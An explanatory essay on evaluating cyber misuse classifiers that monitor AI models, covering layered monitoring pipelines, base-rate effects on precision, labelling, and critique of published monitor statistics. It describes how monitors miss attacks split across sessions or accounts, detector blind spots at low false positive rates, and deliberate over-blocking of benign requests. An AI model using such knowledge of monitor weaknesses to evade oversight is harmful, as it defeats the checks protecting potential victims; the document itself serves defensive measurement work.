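# Ground truth for cyber misuse classifiers when confirmed attacks are rare

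## What a cyber misuse classifier decides, and what would count as a correct answer

A cyber misuse classifier automatically decides whether a prompt, response, conversation or account shows use of an AI model for harmful or high-risk cyber activity, such as writing ransomware or breaking into a company's network. AI companies run these classifiers alongside their models because the models have become very good at this kind of work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers that model's tests and safeguards, reports that Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Defenders want the same skill, since they have to find a flaw before they can patch it. So much security work is dual use, meaning it can serve both attackers and defenders, that a company cannot simply block the whole subject.

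To measure a classifier, testers collect cases with known answers, run the classifier on them and count its mistakes. The ground truth is the answer taken as correct. In its place, testers use a reference label, which may be wrong. Anyone can label pictures of cats by looking at them, but reading the text is often not enough to identify cyber misuse. Evidence that would settle the question, such as a victim or a seized server, seldom reaches the company that runs the model.

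### One request through a monitoring system

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to test a company's web server for a known flaw and then write a program that uses the flaw to get in. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model's training may lead it to refuse, but the monitoring system works separately from the model.

The request first reaches a topical classifier, a fast model that separates cybersecurity content from everything else without judging whether it is malicious. The request about the web server goes on to the next stage, as does a student's question about how websites store passwords, but a question about a recipe does not. OpenAI set the threshold so that at least 90% of cybersecurity content would go on to closer inspection. That figure is the recall for cybersecurity as a topic, not the share of attacks that the system catches.

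A slower model, the safety reasoner, then assigns the content to a category in OpenAI's threat taxonomy, which ranges from low-risk dual use to plainly harmful action. The category determines whether the user may see the response. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page for developers says the company can also send risky traffic to a weaker model, which was GPT-5.2 when GPT-5.3-Codex launched.

In the last stage, OpenAI tracks each account's risk over time through strikes. Sessions that the safety reasoner flags go to further automated analysis and, in certain high-risk cases, to human reviewers. This review covers the activity's potential for real-world harm and the user's apparent intent. It may lead to a warning, loss of access to advanced cyber functions, a suspension or a ban. Security professionals can verify their identity through a trusted access programme, after which the model may help with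 requests it would otherwise refuse.

OpenAI kept this design for GPT-6 Astra. For higher-risk uses, it also kept the activation classifiers it had first deployed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. These classifiers monitor the numerical patterns inside the model while it produces an answer. If the patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while it runs a separate check, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. The activation classifiers also run alongside the older topical classifier, and content flagged by any of these classifiers goes to the safety reasoner. Because activation patterns differ between models, OpenAI trains and tunes the activation classifiers separately for each model, so an error rate measured on one model can't be assumed to hold for its successor.

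Other companies use similar parts. In a post on Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic describes classifiers as one layer alongside access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the common types of detector in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026): general language models prompted to classify, models trained specially for the task, lightweight probes on a model's internal activations, and monitoring of user behaviour over time.

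A layered system is harder to measure because errors compound. If the topical classifier passed 90% of misuse to the safety reasoner, and the safety reasoner caught 80% of what it received, the two together would catch 72%. A figure for the safety reasoner alone would therefore overstate how much misuse the system catches, though later account review might catch some of what the two missed.

### Four outcomes and four rates

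At whatever stage one measures, a yes-or-no decision has four possible outcomes. A true positive is a case of misuse that the classifier flags, and a false negative is one that it misses. A false positive is a benign case that the classifier flags, and a true negative is a benign case that it leaves alone. Writing TP, FN, FP and TN for the number of each, the rates that matter are:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged cases that are truly misuse.
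- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of true misuse cases that the classifier flags.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign cases that the classifier flags.
- Base rate = (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN), the share of all cases that are truly misuse.

If 20 of 1,000 conversations are misuse, and a classifier flags 50 conversations, of which 15 are misuse, its precision is 15/50, or 30%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%. The false positive rate is 35/980, or about 3.6%, and the base rate is 2%. 70% of the flags are wrong, although the classifier flags fewer than 4% of benign conversations. A company could loosely describe either percentage as its rate of false alarms.

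Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which a case is flagged. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also produces more false positives. The harm from a false positive depends on the response that follows. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones that have nothing to do with security. OpenAI also acknowledges that false positives lengthen the queue for automated and human review and can delay the discovery of malicious users.

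Some of the four counts are harder to obtain than others. Reviewers can estimate precision by sorting the flagged cases into true and false positives. Estimating recall also requires counting the false negatives, which are in the much larger body of traffic that nobody had a reason to review. Checking only flagged cases leads to verification bias because the missed cases are never counted.

### Recall depends on what counts as one case

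The formulas don't define a "case". It may be a prompt, the model's response, a whole conversation, an account, or a campaign (all the activity that serves one attack, even across multiple accounts).

In a hypothetical attack, one person sends fifty prompts across five conversations and two accounts. Every prompt serves the attack. The model refuses twenty and gives useful help with the other thirty. The classifier flags four prompts and three of the helpful responses. All seven flags are in two conversations on the same account. The results below count a larger unit, such as a conversation or account, as flagged if any part of it is flagged.

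| Unit | True misuse cases | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 50 | 4 | 8% |
| Helpful response | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| Conversation | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Account | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Campaign | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The classifier and the attacker are the same in every row. If a company wants to ban the attacker, 8% at the prompt level may be enough, provided someone follows up on the flags and links the two accounts. If it wants to withhold each piece of help, 10% is a failure, because 27 of the 30 useful answers got through.

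The rule that one flag is enough also puts innocent users at risk. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one benign prompt in a thousand. A developer who sends 500 prompts then has about a 39% chance of at least one flag, if the errors are independent (1 − 0.999^500). They probably are not, since they will cluster on people whose ordinary work resembles an attack. The risk of false flags is a good reason to require several flags before acting against an account, although each extra flag required lets a careful attacker do more before anyone acts.

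The performance of real detectors also depends on the unit. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, compared detectors on 336 scenarios, with attacks split into harmless-looking pieces across separate sessions. A detector that examined each session alone had 96.2% precision but only 44.6% recall. Their own system, Magnet, records the attack components that each session yields, combines them for each user, and flags the user once they have enough components of any one attack. Its recall was 75.0%. A rival method, which selected the most suspicious messages across a user's sessions, reached 72.0%. Since two different ways of pooling sessions gave nearly the same improvement, most of the gain seems to come from the larger unit rather than from Magnet's design. However, the evidence is narrow because the attacks covered phishing kits and incendiary devices, and each simulated attacker stayed on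 one account.

Real attackers may not stick to one account. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* points out that user-level detection assumes a stable identifier, which a determined attacker can defeat by rotating accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who can open new accounts at will, while a standard monitor scores each request using only the current context. An account can also be too large a unit, since a business that builds on OpenAI's models may serve thousands of people through a single account. OpenAI therefore lets such customers attach an identifier for each end user.

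OpenAI concluded from its threat modelling that serious cyber risk is best assessed by operation or campaign. The accuracy figures in the GPT-5.3-Codex card, however, are for user prompts and assistant responses, the smallest units in the table above. They measure how accurately the safety reasoner classifies individual pieces of text, but they do not measure what share of campaigns OpenAI detects. The unit can also change over a product's life. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI announced a plan to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases, and recall figures from before and after such a change would not be comparable. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes safeguards that already work at the request level, automatically blocking individual requests that may indicate prohibited or high-risk use.

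### Three things a label may record

Even when two careful people agree on the unit to label, they can label the same case differently because they are answering different questions. A label may mean that the content breaks a policy, that the user intends harm, or that harm occurred.

Policy breaches, malicious intent and actual harm often occur separately. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own systems, may ask for a working exploit without having joined a trusted access programme. The request can break the provider's policy even though the tester means well and hurts no one. A thief who asks for a polite password-reset email may break no rule that anyone could detect from the text, but intends to use the email to steal credentials. A would-be extortionist whose ransomware never runs has broken the policy and acted with malicious intent, but has harmed no one.

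Policy violations are the easiest of the three to label, because the answer depends mainly on the text and a written rule. Intent depends on facts outside the text. For high-risk security work, Anthropic draws the line based on who is doing the work and under what authorisation, which the prompt may not reveal. The Frontier Model Forum says malicious intent is very difficult to detect in cyber contexts and recommends looking at clues such as the actor and the type of target. Harm is the most concrete of the three but the hardest for an AI company to observe.

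In OpenAI's system, the safety reasoner assigns content to a policy category, and account review then considers intent and the potential for harm. The safety reasoner's precision is therefore the share of flagged content that belongs in a restricted category. The share of flagged users who are attackers could be far lower, because many professionals do restricted kinds of work every day.

Anthropic's "safety margin" raises the same difficulty. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic counts a blocked benign prompt as a false positive, which seems right, but a tester who scored the classifier against its intended blocking behaviour would mark the same block as correct.

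Isak and Dressman prefer to track what the user has obtained, which is closer to harm, because anyone can disguise intent by mentioning a class project, while the code or text the model produces can be inspected. In their attack data, they counted a run as successful once it had achieved half the items on a list of components, and they put failed attempts in the pool of comparison cases. Their test therefore doesn't count a malicious user whose attempt fails as an attack, though an enforcement team would surely want to know about that user.

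### Why confirmed attacks are few, and what can stand in for them

The most convincing reference label would come from a confirmed case, in which evidence beyond the classifier establishes the misuse. Companies have few confirmed cases, mainly because the harm happens outside their services. The attacker takes code or text from the service and uses it against a third party, and as Isak and Dressman note, the pieces come together only in the attacker's possession, where the provider cannot inspect them. The victim sees a phishing email or an intruder on the network and can rarely tell that a model helped. Attackers also hide their misuse by inventing innocent reasons for their requests, spreading the work over sessions and changing accounts. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted, the operators had split the intrusions into requests that looked plausible when "evaluated in isolation".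 *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) cites this case as evidence that attackers split up their work this way in practice.

Testers therefore draw on five sources of ground truth. Security experts can read cases and label them. Researchers can write or generate synthetic attack traces, which are prompts, conversations or agent sessions that imitate an attack. Authorised testers can run seeded accounts on the live service, whose true status the company knows in advance. Investigators can contribute the confirmed cases they have. Finally, reviewers can sample live traffic, including traffic that no classifier flagged, and label it.

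Companies often combine these. For GPT-6 Astra's misuse monitor, OpenAI built a test set from borderline or plausibly high-risk production traffic, conversations supplied by its investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour it had not observed in production. Subject experts and OpenAI employees validated the examples. Combining sources widens coverage, but the overall score then depends on the proportion of each. If a monitor caught 95% of synthetic attacks and 60% of investigators' cases, its overall recall would be 77.5% on an even mixture and 91.5% on a set with nine synthetic attacks for every investigators' case.

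## What low base rates do to precision and to sample sizes

Testers can measure recall on attacks alone and the false positive rate on benign cases alone, without knowing how common attacks are in live traffic. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are attacks, so it also depends on the base rate. When attacks are rare enough, most flagged cases are benign, even if the false positive rate is low.

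### Precision from recall, false positive rate and base rate

A hypothetical AI service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious, so the base rate is 0.01%. Its classifier has a recall of 80%, so it flags 80 of the malicious accounts. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 benign accounts. Only 80 of the roughly 1,080 flags are correct, a precision of about 7%.

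The same count works for any service. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. The share of all accounts that are both malicious and flagged is r × b, and the share that are both benign and flagged is f × (1 − b). Therefore:

Precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds that an account is malicious by r/f. In the hypothetical service, those odds start at 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies them by 0.8/0.001, or 800, which brings them to about 1 to 12.5. The flag is strong evidence, but malicious accounts are so rare that the flagged account is still probably benign.

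With recall fixed at 80%, precision changes with the false positive rate as follows:

| False positive rate | False flags | All flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 10,079 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,080 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 180 | 44% |
| 0.0009% | 9 | 89 | 90% |

To reach 90% precision, the classifier can wrongly flag only about nine accounts per million. Better recall helps little, because at a false positive rate of 0.1%, even a classifier that caught all 100 malicious accounts in that million would have a precision of only 9%.

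At 7% precision, a company that automatically banned every flagged account would cut off 1,000 innocent customers along with 80 attackers. If it sends the flagged accounts to reviewers instead, they have 1,080 accounts to read rather than a million. Suppose the reviewers confirm 90% of the malicious accounts in the queue and mistake 5% of the benign ones for malicious. They would act against 72 attackers and 50 innocent customers, a precision of 59%. However, the benign accounts were flagged because they resemble attackers, so a 5% error rate may be hard to achieve.

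A company can also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers a population in which few users are hackers. Acting on every signal is then costly, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. The paper's model calculates how long the operator should wait before acting. In simulations, a simplified version of that policy did better than acting after a fixed number of strikes.

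### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Security researchers studied this problem well before AI companies did. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied Bayes' rule to intrusion detection systems, which search network activity for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a positive result by the test's accuracy alone. In the paper's introductory example, a medical test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

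Axelsson's example for intrusion detection is a hypothetical small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. With two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, the base rate is 20 records in a million, or 0.002%. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms.

If ten records count as one event, the site produces 100,000 events a day. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the detector raises one false alarm a day. If it also catches both intrusions, two alarms in three are real. Cutting recall to 70% lowers precision only to 58%. But if the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the officer receives 100 false alarms a day, and precision falls to about 2% even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detection system is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, rather than its ability to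 recognise attacks.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a longer version published in 2000, Axelsson compared this requirement with test results for real detectors. The best came close to meeting it, but several had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. The requirement assumed that an officer would tolerate false alarms as long as they made up no more than about half of all alarms. Nobody had tested this assumption in computer security, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its alerts are false.

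The argument is more reliable than its specific numbers. Axelsson called the probabilities subjective and noted that the choice of unit needed more study. If the unit had been one user's whole day, two compromised users out of 24 would have meant a base rate of about 8%. A detector with 70% recall could then reach 56% precision with a false positive rate as high as 5%. But the larger unit does not remove the difficulty, because each one contains more records and so more chances of a false alarm.

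Rarity also means that almost all unflagged accounts are benign, whether or not the classifier works. In the hypothetical service with a 0.1% false positive rate, 99.998% of unflagged accounts are benign, but the figure would still be 99.99% if the classifier flagged nobody. A company therefore learns almost nothing from this percentage alone about how many attackers it misses.

### False alarms in working security teams

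*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from security operations centres, the teams that review an organisation's security alerts. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate, not a measurement. Practitioners attributed most false alarms to "benign triggers", where a rule correctly detects what it was written to detect, but the activity has a legitimate explanation. For instance, a rule may correctly find an outdated version of Java on a system whose owner has decided to keep it. Other false alarms come from crude rules. One customer sold drop tables, and each sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a database command.

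In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at a US supercomputing centre. Only 0.01% were associated with successful attacks, while at least 27% came from failed attempts and 49% were benign triggers. The share of alerts that were correct is therefore 0.01% if only successful attacks count, and over 27% if failed attempts count too.

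The 0.01% is a share of alerts, and one attack can trigger many of them. In 2021, a single compromised server produced 1,069 alerts of one type. Despite the huge number of alerts, 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period were undetectable from the network alerts. The data come from one research centre with an unusually open network, so other organisations' figures may be quite different. Still, a 2026 survey of the field, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describes Axelsson's constraint as a main cause of alert fatigue today.

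Some security teams use "false positive rate" loosely to mean the share of alerts that are false. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) cites a team that reported cutting its false positive rate from 78% to 48%. These figures are almost certainly shares of alerts, because under the definition used for classifiers, a 48% rate would mean flagging nearly half of all harmless activity.

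Uber monitors the AI agents its employees use for signs of attacks and data leaks, and its detector was much less precise in live use than in testing. In *ADR*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the detector on 302 tasks, 42 of them malicious. It caught 28 of the 42 and raised no false alarms. In live use, analysts judged 34% of its alerts to be true positives, 49% to be false positives, and 17% to be correct detections of harmless activity, mostly Uber's own security testing. The most common true positives were exposed passwords and other credentials, which are far more frequent than attacks, so precision for attacks alone could be well below 34%.

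### Converting precision to another base rate

Malicious tasks made up 13.9% of Uber's test, a far higher share than in ordinary use. Testers enrich test sets with attacks because a realistic mixture would contain hardly any. The precision they measure applies only to the enriched set, but they can convert it to the precision expected at the attack rate in ordinary use.

Suppose a test set has 500 malicious and 500 benign accounts, and the classifier flags 400 of the malicious ones and 5 of the benign ones. Its precision is 400/405, or 98.8%. Brabec and Machlica (2018), in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, give a formula for the precision to expect elsewhere. With b₀ for the base rate in the test set and b₁ for the base rate in live traffic:

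Adjusted precision = (b₁/b₀ × TP) / (b₁/b₀ × TP + (1 − b₁)/(1 − b₀) × FP)

For the hypothetical service, b₁ is 0.0001. The 400 true positives shrink to 0.0001/0.5 × 400 = 0.08, and the 5 false positives grow to 0.9999/0.5 × 5, or about 10. The adjusted precision is 0.08/10.08, or 0.8%, compared with nearly 99% on the test set.

The conversion works only if recall and the false positive rate are the same in the test set and in deployment. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) state in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* that the proportions of malicious and benign cases may change, but the cases within each group must follow the same distribution. Testers break this condition when they fill the benign half with hard negatives, which are benign cases chosen because they look like attacks.

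Suppose hard negatives make up 1% of the service's benign accounts, and the classifier flags 10% of them and 0.01% of other benign accounts. The overall false positive rate is then about 0.11%, and precision is about 7%. A tester who measured only hard negatives would use 10% as the overall rate and predict a precision of 0.08%, more than 80 times too low. Testing only on easy benign requests, such as cooking questions, would make the predicted precision too high. Testers can avoid both errors by measuring the false positive rate separately for each kind of benign account and weighting it by how common that kind is, which requires some knowledge of live traffic.

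Axelsson suspected a similar problem in a large intrusion detector test funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. On previously unseen attacks, the detectors' recall dropped sharply, but their false positive rates barely changed. Axelsson guessed that the testers had varied the attacks but kept the same background traffic, so the detectors were never tested on unfamiliar benign activity.

The base rate can change which classifier looks better. Classifier A has 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, while classifier B has 40% recall and a 0.01% false positive rate. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is a common way to rank them. On a test set that is half attacks, A scores 0.89 and B scores 0.57. At the hypothetical service's base rate, A scores 0.14 and B scores 0.33. Brabec and colleagues warn that a researcher could pick a base rate that makes a preferred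 method look better, and they recommend plotting the score across a range of base rates.

They also advise against discarding cases to make a test set match the real base rate. In one experiment, they used an image classifier to find agamas, a kind of lizard, which appeared in one image in 1,000. Thirty times, they randomly removed other images from the full set until agamas made up 1% of what remained. Each reduced set still had 5,000 images, but the precision estimates varied considerably between sets. Keeping all the images and converting the result to a 1% base rate avoided that extra error.

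### How many labelled cases a claim needs

Someone still has to measure the rates that go into the formula. In the hypothetical service, reviewers who labelled accounts at random would need to label about 100,000 to find ten malicious ones. At five minutes each, that is over 8,000 hours of work, or more than four years for one person. Ten malicious accounts are also too few to estimate recall precisely. If the classifier had flagged eight of them, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from about 44% to 97%, even assuming that every label is correct. Plain random sampling is therefore impractical at this base rate, but a company can reduce the work by sampling suspicious accounts more heavily.

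Benign accounts are plentiful, but proving a very low false positive rate takes a lot of them. If a classifier flags none of n benign cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). This is because a classifier with false positive rate f has a (1 − f)ⁿ chance of flagging none of n independent benign cases, and that chance falls to 5% when n × f is about 3.

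A test with no false positives in 3,000 benign cases is thus still consistent with a false positive rate of 0.1%. In the hypothetical service, that rate would produce 1,000 false flags and 7% precision. To support a claim of 90% precision at 80% recall, the classifier would have to produce no false flags on about 340,000 benign accounts. Uber's detector flagged none of 260 benign tasks, but its false positive rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Uber's system processes over 10,000 agent sessions a day, so that rate would mean more than 100 false alarms daily.

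A few false positives in a test make the estimated false positive rate only slightly more reliable. Brabec and colleagues point out that at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a set of 10,000 benign cases yields only about ten false positives. If a tester observes ten, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. For the hypothetical service, precision could then range from about 4% to 14%, even if recall were known exactly.

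Uncertainty in precision depends on the relative, rather than absolute, errors in recall and the false positive rate. Brabec and colleagues prove that, even at the base rate where the interval for precision is widest, its width is no more than the larger of these two relative errors. In their example, recall is 60% with a margin of 6 points, and the false positive rate is 0.1% with a margin of 0.01 points. Both relative errors are 10%, so the interval for precision is at most 10 percentage points wide. If the margin on the false positive rate grows to 0.05 points, the interval can be as much as 31 points wide.

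### What accuracy and AUROC leave out

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless when attacks are rare. In the hypothetical service, a classifier that never flagged anyone would be 99.99% accurate. The classifier with 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate makes about 1,020 mistakes, so it looks worse, at 99.90%. Brabec and Machlica cite a review of 517 papers on imbalanced classification, 201 of which used accuracy as a measure. They also came across several papers whose proposed method was less accurate than always guessing the more common class.

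AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing tests, but it gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0% to 100%. If a company can tolerate a rate of at most 0.01%, then 99.99% of the area covers thresholds it would never use. A detector that caught no attacks until its false positive rate reached 5%, and every attack after that, would catch nothing at the rate this company can tolerate, yet its AUROC would be 0.95.

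Uetz and colleagues have a reasonable case for using AUROC. They rank alerts by risk for analysts who work down the list until they run out of time, so there is no fixed threshold, and security teams differ in how far they get. Their best combination of rules had an average AUROC of 0.92 across eight datasets, compared with 0.72 for ranking alerts by severity. But a classifier that blocks requests or bans accounts does have a threshold, and only the errors at that threshold affect its users.

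*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. It tests four detectors that use a model's internal signals and a simpler one that looks for unusual text, each on four open chat models and twelve families of jailbreak.

They first set each threshold to flag 5% of benign prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the same thresholds to prompts from real chatbot users. On one set of real prompts, a detector called MTK had a false positive rate between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. On a second set, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had false positive rates above 5%. The rates rose because the curated prompts were easier, not because the calibration sample was small, since 200 real prompts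 gave MTK a threshold with fewer false positives. Precision measured on the curated prompts therefore can't be converted to a different base rate, because the conversion assumes that the false positive rate stays the same.

Resetting the thresholds on real prompts brought MTK's false positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it also reduced recall. On Llama-2, MTK's average recall across the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. For one family, which adds a specially constructed string to the request, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 on Llama-3 but caught only 0.2% of the attacks. On Llama-2, its recall for that family jumped from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A company that set its threshold to give a 5.4% false positive rate would miss most of these attacks, and it could not tell this from the AUROC.

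At a stricter target of 1%, none of the four internal detectors averaged more than 41.6% recall on any model. On Llama-3, choosing by AUROC would also have meant picking the worse detector at this target. MTK had a higher average AUROC than a linear probe on the model's internal activations (0.962 against 0.938), but it caught 17.4% of attacks while the probe caught 41.6%.

These were small, older models and general jailbreaks rather than cyberattacks, and the attackers did not try to evade the detectors, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about the classifiers that AI companies run. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting recall for each attack family at a stated, low false positive rate and checking that rate on realistic traffic. This advice applies more easily to those classifiers. But for the hypothetical service, even a 1% false positive rate is over a thousand times too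 high for 90% precision. The researchers checked false positive rates on 500 prompts from each set of real traffic. By the rule of three, a detector that flagged none of the 500 could still have a false positive rate as high as 0.6%.

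## Labels from security experts and from models

Cybersecurity experts provided the reference labels for the safety reasoner in OpenAI's monitoring system. An expert can recognise a working exploit in code that others would mistake for ordinary programming. But experts are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another, so companies also use AI models to label cases.

### How experts label a test set

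Labelling starts from a written policy, such as the taxonomy OpenAI wrote for GPT-5.3-Codex, which has three main categories. Low-risk dual use is legitimate or educational security work that could plausibly help an attacker. High-risk dual use includes complex exploitation techniques, large-scale scanning and vulnerability research by AI agents, if the activity stops short of stealing data, deploying malware or doing other damage. Harmful actions do such damage to systems that belong to someone else. The safety reasoner has to separate the last two categories, together called restricted content, from everything else.

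Definitions like these leave many cases undecided. Two experts could agree that scanning ten of one's own servers is low-risk and that scanning ten million addresses is high-risk, but disagree about scanning ten thousand. A labelling guide settles such questions with worked examples on both sides of the threshold. It also needs a rule for what labellers should assume when a user claims to have permission.

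Testers then choose the cases, usually for an enriched test set. At least two experts should label each case without seeing each other's answer or the classifier's. An expert who knows that the classifier flagged a prompt may lean towards agreeing, which would make the classifier look more accurate than it is.

Before the main round, the experts calibrate by labeling a trial batch, comparing answers and rewriting the parts of the guide that caused disagreements. Disagreements in the main round go to adjudication, in which a third expert decides or the original two discuss the case.

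Testers should keep the experts' original labels after adjudication, because the adjudicator's rulings can change a classifier's measured recall. Suppose a test set has 100 restricted prompts. Both experts labeled 80 of them restricted, and an adjudicator ruled the other 20 restricted after the experts disagreed. A classifier that catches 72 of the 80 agreed prompts and 6 of the 20 disputed ones has a recall of 78%. If the adjudicator had ruled all 20 disputed prompts permissible, the same classifier would have a recall of 90%.

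Cybersecurity experts labelled the safety reasoner's test examples by hand, and OpenAI says the labels were "cross calibrated". The GPT-5.3-Codex card doesn't report how many experts labelled each example or how often they agreed. It acknowledges that experts may disagree about edge cases even with a shared taxonomy, and that training and calibration reduce this disagreement but don't eliminate it. An agreement figure would be especially useful here because OpenAI deliberately included borderline cases between low-risk and high-risk dual use, where a small difference in judgement changes the label.

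### Measuring agreement when restricted content is rare

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases to which two labellers give the same label. It can be high by chance when labellers mark few prompts as restricted. Two labellers who each mark a random 2% of prompts as restricted will agree on about 96% of prompts, nearly all of which neither marked.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

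κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each labeller kept their own number of "restricted" labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, so the two careless labellers would score about 0.

However, kappa also changes with the share of cases that are restricted. Suppose two experts each recognise 90% of restricted prompts, wrongly mark 5% of permitted ones, and make their mistakes independently. The table shows the results when they label three sets with different shares of restricted prompts. Positive agreement is the chance that one expert marks a prompt as restricted, given that the other has.

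| Prompts truly restricted | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 0.72 | 86% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.56 | 62% |
| 2% | 90% | 0.23 | 28% |

In the last row, each expert marks 6.7% of prompts as restricted. Chance agreement is therefore 0.067² + 0.933², or about 87.5%, and observed agreement is 90.3%. Kappa is the 2.8-point improvement over chance divided by the 12.5 points possible, or 0.23. Someone who saw only the kappas would think the experts labelling the third set were much worse than those labelling the first.

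Feinstein and Cicchetti described this behaviour in *High Agreement but Low Kappa* (1990). The low kappa reflects a real problem, although it is sometimes treated as a flaw in the statistic. When only 2% of prompts are restricted, most of the prompts that an expert marks as restricted are mistakes, and the other expert usually doesn't make the same ones. A "restricted" label from either expert is therefore less likely to be correct than it would be if restricted prompts were more common, even with no change in the experts' skill.

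Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended reporting agreement on positive and negative cases separately. Publishing the four underlying counts would be better, because readers could calculate any agreement statistic from them. A kappa measured on an enriched set is not a reliable estimate of how well the same experts would agree on live traffic.

### The published figures for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI reported these results for the two stages of its monitoring system:

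| Stage and material | What it must separate | Source of labels | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Cybersecurity from other content | Machine-made | Over 90% | Not given |
| Safety reasoner, user prompts | Restricted from other content | Experts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Safety reasoner, model responses | Restricted from other content | Experts | 88.8% | 24.1% |

According to the experts, about 63 of every 100 prompts that the safety reasoner flagged were not restricted. For responses, the number was about 76. OpenAI explained that it had favoured high recall over precision, so its safeguards would sometimes block low-risk use. The company also listed "system reliability" above 99.9% for both stages without defining the term, which presumably refers to how dependably the monitors run rather than how accurate they are.

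The missing number is the share of test cases that were restricted. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can work out the false positive rate. If b is that share, r is recall and p is precision, the formula for precision can be rearranged to give:

False positive rate = r × (1 − p)/p × b/(1 − b)

| Test cases truly restricted | False positive rate, prompts | False positive rate, responses |
|---|---|---|
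| 1% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 14.7% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 33.0% | 69.9% |

These possibilities describe very different classifiers. If 5% of the test prompts were restricted, a flag multiplies the odds that a prompt is restricted by about 11, but if 20% were, it multiplies them by only 2.4. Flagging cases at random gives a precision equal to the share that are restricted. As long as the safety reasoner does better than random, its published precision figures imply that fewer than 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the responses were restricted.

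Even with the missing share, a reader could not use the test precision to estimate precision on live traffic, because the test consisted of challenging examples, and the reasoner probably makes more mistakes on those than on routine questions.

The card doesn't give the number of test cases either, so the uncertainty in the recall figures is unknown. For example, 77.8% recall could come from catching 14 of 18 restricted prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 94%, or 700 of 900, with an interval from about 75% to 80%.

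One group of test examples was successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. They are useful for testing whether a known weakness has been fixed, but they make comparisons with the earlier version unfair, because its recall on them is zero by construction. A new version that caught half of them would look like an improvement, even if it had started to miss just as many attacks of other kinds.

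It is also unclear whether 77.8% is higher or lower than recall in live use. Past misses are probably harder to detect than the average restricted prompt, which would make the test result too low. But a test set can only include jailbreaks that someone has noticed, and the monitor may do worst on the rest, which would make the result too high.

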